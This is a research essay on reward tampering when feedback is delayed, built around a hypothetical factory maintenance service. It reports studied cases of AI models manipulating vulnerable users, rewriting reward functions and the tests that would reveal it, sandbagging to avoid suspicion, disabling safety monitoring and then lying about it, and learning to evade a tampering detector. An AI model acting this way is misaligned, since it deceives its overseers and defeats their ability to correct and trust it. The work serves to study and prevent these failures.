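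A transcript from their ordinary training runs illustrates how such a slant can work. Two applicants, one Welsh and one English, were otherwise identical teachers who earned $61,468 a year and had expenses of $61,113. The data marked the Welsh applicant for acceptance, and the summary described the figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. The English applicant was marked for rejection, and that summary pointed out that the same figures left very little disposable income.

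The frozen model had no agreed code with Gemini, but it didn't need one because any reader might react to a discouraging tone. Similarly, the factory's mechanics have no interest in helping the service get a high rating, but they may still raise the alarm thresholds if the plan calls for it. Freezing or replacing whoever acts second prevents the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still steer someone else.

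The decisions that counted as correct in this experiment were biased from the start, and approval based on outcomes passed this bias on to the summaries, even though nobody falsified an outcome. The result is strong evidence that myopic training offers little protection once approval depends on outcomes, though it comes from a single two-step task designed to reward the hack.

### Six ways to build approval

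Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the factory they would look like this:

1. The manager imagines finishing the job personally and approves whatever would help. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, because a repair strategy that the manager couldn't carry through gets no credit.
2. The manager predicts how useful the plan will be if the service carries on with the job, without watching what it does. Judging a plan is easier than devising one, so this allows more strategies. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and MONA's main experiments used it.
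3. The manager hands the prediction to somebody better at it, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. Traders in a market on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bet accordingly. The overseer would then approve the hack without ever learning of it.
4. The manager finishes the job in an accurate simulator, or in reality, and bases the approval on the result. This rules out hacks that the manager would almost never complete. It doesn't rule out nudging the manager into completing one by accident, which is what happened with the frozen model.
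5. The service itself finishes the job in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it leaves out the ratings database, training there at least can't reward the service for editing the database.
6. The job runs to its end in reality, and the approval reproduces the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would make from the final reward. Nothing remains of MONA's protection.

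Simulated hindsight in the shop comes closest to the fourth option, because only the customer acts after the conversation. A simulated month in which the service also orders parts and answers the mechanics fits the fifth. How to classify real hindsight depends on whether the service keeps running. If the developer switches it off on day 0 and the mechanics carry out the plan, a day-35 rating resembles the real-world version of the fourth option. If the service keeps working all month and the rating trains everything it does, the developer has gone back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

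MONA's developers have been somewhat inconsistent about the third option. In a post announcing the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, as long as nobody checks what actually happens. The paper's warning about traders seems right, because an accurate enough forecast of a flawed measurement reproduces the flaw.

In the discussion under the post, one of the developers accepted a small amount of real hindsight, recommending that the overseer of an agent that operates a computer see the immediate result of each action. This would help an overseer who carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link while the agent is booking a table. The plant manager could also check that a parts order went through before scoring it. With a few minutes of hindsight, an overseer can catch simple mistakes, and the service has very little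 time to tamper.

### Two different failures, and a real disagreement

The two papers largely treat different problems. In the shop, the customer's forecast is false but the record of the outcome is true. In the loan task, judging the summary on the spot works well enough, but the outcome is biased. Farquhar and colleagues draw the same distinction, describing the flattery and false claims that Liang and colleagues target as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent.

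The two groups still disagree about what to do. Liang and colleagues don't want evaluators to have to predict consequences, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want approval to rest only on such predictions. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues would keep the early rating and address its weaknesses with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided.

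The disagreement is sharpest over simulators. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate, because the evaluator's feedback will have a better basis. On Farquhar and colleagues' scale, a more accurate simulator can be more dangerous because it also reproduces the opportunities for reward hacking. Both claims can be true of the same simulator. A better model of bearing wear helps the manager, but a better model of how the manager reacts to messages lets the service practise influencing those reactions. A developer can choose what to simulate accurately, and should leave the people who judge the service out of the simulation.

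Neither paper reports an experiment in which the agent can both mislead the evaluator at the start and falsify the outcome later. The maintenance service can both exaggerate the benefits of its plan on day 0 and relabel stops on day 20, so the developer has to decide which is easier to prevent. Usually it will be the exaggeration, because an engineer can check a plan's claims in an afternoon, while guarding a log, a database and a manager's opinions takes weeks.

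### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Developers can train an AI on real, delayed outcomes without giving it any influence over them, but only for certain tasks. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how to do this with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The danger with an ordinary oracle is that its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If it announces that a company will fail, investors may pull out and cause the failure.

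Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, which goes into a sealed store.
2. A random draw then decides, with a small probability, that nobody will ever read this answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

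Suppose the question is how many breakdowns the factory will have next month. Call the true number F and the oracle's answer o, and let I be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

reward = −I × (F − o)²

Only the erasures matter to the oracle, and its average reward in those cases is

−(variance of F after an erasure) − (average F after an erasure − o)²

Nobody reads the forecast o after it is erased, so o can't affect F or its variance. The oracle does best by setting o to the average number of breakdowns that would occur if nobody saw the forecast. Manipulating readers brings no reward, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its forecast.

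Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network that predicted their profits. When the network published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise earn 6 would therefore earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network trained only on erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not, because it kept predicting 6 for a company that went on to earn 7.8. An oracle trained on published predictions could get this company exactly right by predicting 10.5, which would itself raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

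Counterfactual oracles suit warnings particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the service warns that a bearing will fail, the mechanics replace it and it doesn't fail, so ordinary late scoring would count the warning as an error. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody heard the warning, which is what the mechanics need to know.

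The scheme requires a secure automated scorer. It also requires that people not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the second answer would then influence the outcome. Other people's oracles can cause the same problem. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagined several groups that each build an oracle to predict the same market. When one oracle's answer is erased, the others' answers are still public, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced and may still make manipulative predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* likewise argues that the safety of such designs depends on the exact counterfactual and on how multiple oracles interact.

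The scheme doesn't work for a maintenance plan, because the plan is meant to change what happens. If nobody reads it, nobody replaces the bearings, and the month's breakdowns are the same whether the plan was excellent or terrible. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs. If the mechanics carried out the plan while it was hidden from the manager, the outcome would depend on the plan, but the plan could again include raising the alarm thresholds.

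The developer could instead have the service forecast which machines will fail and have people write the plan. Forecasts can cover forty machines at once, since Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions under one erasure, but the factory loses a month of useful warnings with each erasure. Starting with old records may reduce that loss. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast events whose outcomes are already known, while withholding everything that came to light after the forecast date. A forecast of March 2024 made today can't change what happened that month. The records must be accurate, though, and they contain little evidence about repairs that nobody tried.

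For tasks where people have to act on the answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. Engineers could write ten acceptable plans, none of which touches alarms, log categories or permissions, and let the service pick one. The late outcome could then determine the reward with much less risk, provided that the service does nothing except choose from the list. However, the service could no longer come up with a better plan than those the engineers wrote.

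### Four schedules for the maintenance plan

It can take more than a month to tell whether a repair worked, so suppose the developer considers keeping the log open until day 90 and having the manager rate the plan then. The table compares this with a rating on day 0, a rating after a simulated outcome, and a day-0 rating that someone checks for accuracy on day 90. In every case, the service keeps running, and training uses the rating on the day the manager gives it.

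| Schedule | What the evaluator learns before rating | Routes still open to the service |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on day 0 | The plan's contents and the measured condition of the machines | Persuasion in the plan's text; the stored rating, for a few hours |
| Rating after a simulation | The same, plus a forecast of downtime that is only as good as the simulator | Persuasion in the text; the simulator's errors and anything it reads; the stored rating, for a few hours |
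| Rating on day 90 | What the log records, including faults that no one foresaw | The log, the recording rules, the manager's standards and the stored rating, for up to 90 days |
| Day-0 rating, with day-90 data used only to check the raters | The same as on day 0, plus lessons from earlier plans | The same as on day 0; false day-90 data can also mislead the raters about later plans |

Waiting until day 90 gives the manager the most information, but it also gives the service the most time to find an opening. In the earlier illustration, where each day brought a 2% chance of an opening, the chance of at least one within 90 days was 84%. By then the manager may also have adopted the service's view of what is normal, so some of the added information could come from the agent they are judging.

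Under the last schedule, the developer trains on the day-0 rating and never revises it, so late outcomes don't affect the score. On day 90, an engineer from outside the factory examines a random selection of machines, and the developer compares the findings with the raters' predictions. Following a rule from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the developer selects the machines only after the service has acted, in a way it can't predict. The service then can't reserve its careful work for the machines the engineer will examine. Christiano uses the selected cases to train the system, whereas the developer here uses them only to grade the raters.

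The raters have to write down probabilities on day 0 so that they can be graded later. Suppose a rater gives each of twenty bearings a 30% chance of failing by day 90 if the mechanics leave it in place, and they leave all twenty. About six should fail. If eleven do, the rater was probably too optimistic, since a result at least that bad would occur less than 2% of the time if the 30% were right and the failures were independent. The developer can then retrain that rater or give their scores less weight on later plans. Bearings that the mechanics replace can't be used to grade the raters, because nobody finds out whether the old ones would have failed.

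The engineer has to examine the machines, not the log. If raters know that their accuracy will be measured against the log, they have a reason to predict what will be recorded there. Like the traders in the loan market, they therefore have a reason to give high scores to plans that falsify the record.

Under this schedule, a plan whose merits nobody recognised on day 0 keeps its low score, and what the manager learns about the packing line benefits only later plans. The developer can't avoid this drawback, but it seems acceptable for a service that runs all month with access to the factory's computers. A day-90 rating makes more sense if the developer can switch the service off on day 0, if neither the plan nor the staff can tamper with the instruments that measure downtime, and if the raters' day-0 forecasts have turned out to be little better than guesses.

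## Testing whether a trained agent tampers during the delay

Once the developer has chosen a schedule, a reviewer has to check what the trained service does under it. The ratings alone can't show whether the service tampered, since successful tampering raises them just as good repairs do. The reviewer needs separate evidence of the rating, the manager's standards and the condition of the machines, kept where the service can't affect it.

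### Three gaps that add up to the whole error

Suppose the manager rates the plan on day 35 and the developer trains on the rating on day 42. Let L be an accurate record of the month's breakdowns and L′ the log that the manager reads. Let f₀ be the manager's standards on day 0, which turn a log into a rating, and f₃₅ their standards on day 35. Then

rating used − f₀(L) = [rating used − f₃₅(L′)] + [f₃₅(L′) − f₀(L′)] + [f₀(L′) − f₀(L)]

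The brackets isolate the feedback channel, the evaluator and the measured outcome, in that order. For example, the developer may train on a 5 although the manager gave a 4. On day 0, the manager would have given the same log a 3 and an accurate log a 2. The total error is 3 points, and each route contributes 1.

| What the reviewer compares | Route it covers | Innocent causes of a gap | Tampering it misses |
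|---|---|---|---|
| The rating the manager gave and the rating training used | Feedback channel | Software faults, typing errors | Persuasion, false log entries |
| Sealed early ratings and late ratings of the same material | Evaluator | New knowledge, a change of mood | False log entries, changes to the stored rating, persuasion before the early ratings |
| The log and an independent inspection | Measured outcome | Honest recording mistakes | Persuasion, changes to the stored rating |

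The channel gap is the easiest to measure. Kumar and colleagues measure it in REALab by comparing the value the feedback provider writes to the blocks with the value the agent later reads. In the factory, the manager could sign a paper copy of the rating on day 35, and the reviewer could check it against the number in the training records. The reviewer should also count the ratings, because a missing rating can't be compared. Cursor's coding model, for example, kept its failures out of training altogether.

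A mismatch doesn't prove that the agent was after reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that random exploration or the environment itself can also disturb the feedback. They recommend comparing both the corruption and the performance on the real task with those of a baseline agent. A suitable baseline for the factory would be a version of the service trained on ratings it couldn't change.

A clean way to measure the evaluator gap is to have the manager rate ten old logs on day 0, before opening the plan, and rate the same ten again on day 35, mixed in with unfamiliar ones. The old logs haven't changed, so any general rise in the ratings must come from a change in the manager. Comparing the manager's sealed day-0 rating of the plan with the day-35 rating is less reliable because the manager has read the log in between. An honest month that went better than expected would also produce a gap.

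The manager may still have changed for a good reason, such as the discovery about the packing line. Managers at similar factories who had no contact with the service can provide a comparison. Better still, the developer could decide at random each month whether the service may write to the manager. If the ratings of old logs rise mainly in the months with messages, the messages are probably the cause. The reviewer can then read them to judge whether they were accurate.

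To check the measured outcome, the reviewer needs facts that don't come from the log, much as Farquhar and colleagues scored programs with tests hidden from the model. Suppose the month had 40 stops and the service relabelled 12 of them. An engineer who investigates five stops at random has about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the 12. This works only if the stops are in the log under some label. If the service raised the alarm thresholds instead, many faults will have left no entry, so the engineer has to check randomly chosen machines or hours.

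Small samples are a problem for all three tests. If the service tampers with 5% of its monthly plans, there is a 54% chance that a year passes without a case. Twelve months without a case would rule out only tampering rates above 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The reviewer can get more data from simulated months, but the service may recognise them as tests.

An agent that tampers may also settle for less than the best score to avoid attracting attention. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who investigated only plans with a rating of 5 would miss a service that got a 4 through falsification.

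### A detector that failed once an agent trained against it

A test that recognises tampering could also be used to penalise it. Uesato and colleagues tried this in REALab. They trained a neural network on labelled examples of agents that did and didn't tamper, and used its estimated probability of tampering as a penalty. They ended the episode whenever the probability passed 0.5, so that the agent couldn't go on to overwrite the penalty.

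The detector looked excellent beforehand. It caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that hadn't been used to train it. It also never cut short an episode of the agent that learned from secure rewards, so it wasn't just flagging every episode. Using the detector as an extra penalty for that secure agent reduced accidental disturbances of the blocks from 6% of episodes to 2%.

Then Uesato and colleagues trained a standard agent against it. Earlier agents had carried one block straight into position, but this one eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff. It took longer to learn this than an ordinary agent took to learn to tamper, so a reviewer who stopped watching halfway through training might have concluded that the penalty worked.

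The same problem affects language models. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor useful early in training may miss reward hacking later, because penalising detected hacks leaves only undetected ones rewarded. Their alternative to penalties, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from flagged attempts into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This prevented hacks in their experiments, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

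Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector only to inform the decision whether to deploy the agent, and keeping it out of training. This makes the detector more trustworthy because the agent gets no reward for finding the detector's blind spots, although it may still evade detection by chance.

Training new versions until one passes the test can select for tampering that the test misses. Suppose the test misses 10% of the versions that tamper. If the first twenty versions all tamper, and the misses are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them passes. The developer would do better to find out why a version failed before training another, and to keep an unused test for the final decision. It also helps to test versions saved throughout the run. If the test detects tampering in week 2 but not in week 6, the agent may have stopped, or it may have found a form of tampering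 that the test doesn't catch.

### An incentive in the set-up and a motive in the model

All the remedies so far change the training incentives. But a training set-up can reward tampering without producing an agent that wants reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior, and needn't become the agent's goal. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the agent has them and they lead to rewarded actions. A maintenance service whose good ratings all came from replacing worn bearings might learn to do that and never consider the rating.

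This is a good reason not to infer an agent's goals from a causal diagram. It is a weaker reason to leave a tampering route open, because training will reinforce accidental tampering as readily as planned tampering. Whether the agent tampers out of habit or in pursuit of a goal matters most after the developer closes a route. A service that has learned a habit of relabelling stops will probably do nothing worse once the labels are locked, whereas one whose goal is a high rating can move on to the database or the manager. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to give the service a kind of opportunity to tamper that it never had in training.

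*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a more direct way to look for the motive. Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can reliably earn reward without any concept of reward, so they call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about its grader (whatever scores the model, usually a program) guide its actions.

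They tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment changed what each version believed about its grader:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
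2. It wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the o3 version on the first set and another copy on the second. None of the documents described an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The test needs documents that give the parties opposing preferences. In early trials, the documents included only one party's preference, and models trained to please a different party assumed that party wanted the same thing. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from a change in behavior whom the model was trying to please.

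In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish without it. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts.

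A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a task closer to the factory's. In that task, the model is worse off unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty again depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test always identified whom a copy had been trained to please. Another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

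These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Turner's essay, which is that reinforcement learning would hardly ever make a model care what its grader rewards. But they don't show that the late version would tamper, because breaking a promise to get the reward for a finished task doesn't alter the grader. The trend also varied between tasks, and the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which may be why both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before. Some models recognised such set-ups as tests. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users may have been an attempt to earn reward.

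The LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers.

Differences in how varied the training is could matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

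Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training tasks. If they all concern maintenance, a habit of replacing worn bearings can earn reward in any of them. If they cover 1,000 unrelated jobs, that habit helps in about ten tasks, while working out what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, reaches a similar conclusion: enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

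On this account, a service trained only on one factory's plans would be less likely to become reward-seeking than the general-purpose language model it was probably built from. A developer who starts with a general-purpose model should test it before the first rating arrives.

When feedback is delayed, it also matters how far ahead an agent's motive extends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes a family of motives centered on doing well in training and evaluations. It presents the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, and several related motives as at least as plausible. An agent that cares only about the score for its present action has no reason to request write access on day 0 for use on day 28, but an agent that cares about the whole month's score does. A reviewer who tests only single replies could find the second agent harmless.

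### What language models have done when tampering paid

In the best-known early experiment, by Denison and colleagues, models trained on a series of gameable tasks sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function. A model trained on the whole series did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward function in 100,000 attempts.

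At that rate, about 0.14%, a service writing one plan a month would tamper roughly once in sixty years. A developer who ran it in a thousand factories would see about 16 cases a year. Both calculations assume that the rate carries over to a very different task and that later training doesn't reinforce successful tampering. The second assumption is especially doubtful for a service that learns from its own ratings.

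Williams and colleagues (2024) studied influence on the evaluator by training chatbots on approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users to get their approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

That result is a problem for tests that rely on averages. A random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including nobody from the vulnerable 2%. If the maintenance service works for many managers, the reviewer should calculate the evaluator gap separately for each manager, and include some who are new to the job or rely heavily on the service's advice.

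*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) put language models through four games with built-in loopholes, one of which allowed reward tampering. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Højmark and colleagues report that some saved versions of o3 searched for the script that graded them in up to a third of attempts on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. An agent that wanted to tamper would probably begin by reading the grading script, though reading it isn't itself tampering.

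Some attacks on oversight have nothing to do with reward. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. The cases show that agents will sometimes disable a safeguard, and a reviewer of the factory's service should take this into account. They don't show that the agents were seeking reward, since an agent might remove a monitor simply because it was in the way of a task.

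### An experiment that would change only the delay

None of these experiments varies only the feedback delay. Feedback in REALab always arrives on the next step. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent looked, and Liang and colleagues changed both when the evaluator gave the rating and what the evaluator knew. The claim that longer delays lead to more tampering therefore rests on the causal argument and on calculations such as the earlier one, which assumed a 2% chance of an opening each day.

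A direct test is hard to design because a longer delay usually changes other things too. The evaluator sees more of the outcome, the agent takes more actions that share the credit for one rating, and the policy changes more before the rating arrives.

An experimenter could keep all of these constant in a simulated factory. Every episode would last 90 days, with the same jobs for the service and the same number of actions. The log would cover only the first 28 days, so every evaluator would judge the same period, and training would wait until the simulation had ended. The experimenter would change only the day the rating becomes final, setting it to day 28, 42, 60 or 90. Nothing that happens after that day can alter the rating, so the agent has the same incentives as it would if training used the rating as soon as it became final.

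Two series of runs would help to separate the routes:

| Series | Manager rates the plan | Rating becomes final | Routes that stay open longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On day 28, 42, 60 or 90 | The same day | The manager's opinions, and the log, which stays editable until the manager reads it |
| B | Always on day 28 | On day 28, 42, 60 or 90 | The stored rating |

The experimenter would credit every action in the episode with the undiscounted rating. A control group would train on the simulator's own record of downtime, which the service can't alter. This group would show how often an agent disturbs the log or the database by accident. A language model could play the manager. To measure the evaluator gap, the experimenter would show the same log to a copy that had received none of the service's messages.

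The simulation could create openings at random on 2% of days. The chance of at least one would then be 43% by day 28, 57% by day 42, 70% by day 60 and 84% by day 90. If the trained service used every opening, its tampering rate would match these figures. A lower but rising curve would mean it used only some of them. A flat curve near the control group's level would be ambiguous, because the service might never have discovered that tampering increases its reward. The experimenter should therefore repeat the runs with a service that already tampers occasionally, say in 5% of episodes.

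The experimenter would need about 200 test episodes for each delay to distinguish a tampering rate of 10% from one of 20%. But episodes from a single training run can't show how much the result depends on luck during training. Since tampering rates varied widely between runs of the standard agent in REALab, ten separate training runs for each delay would be a sensible minimum.
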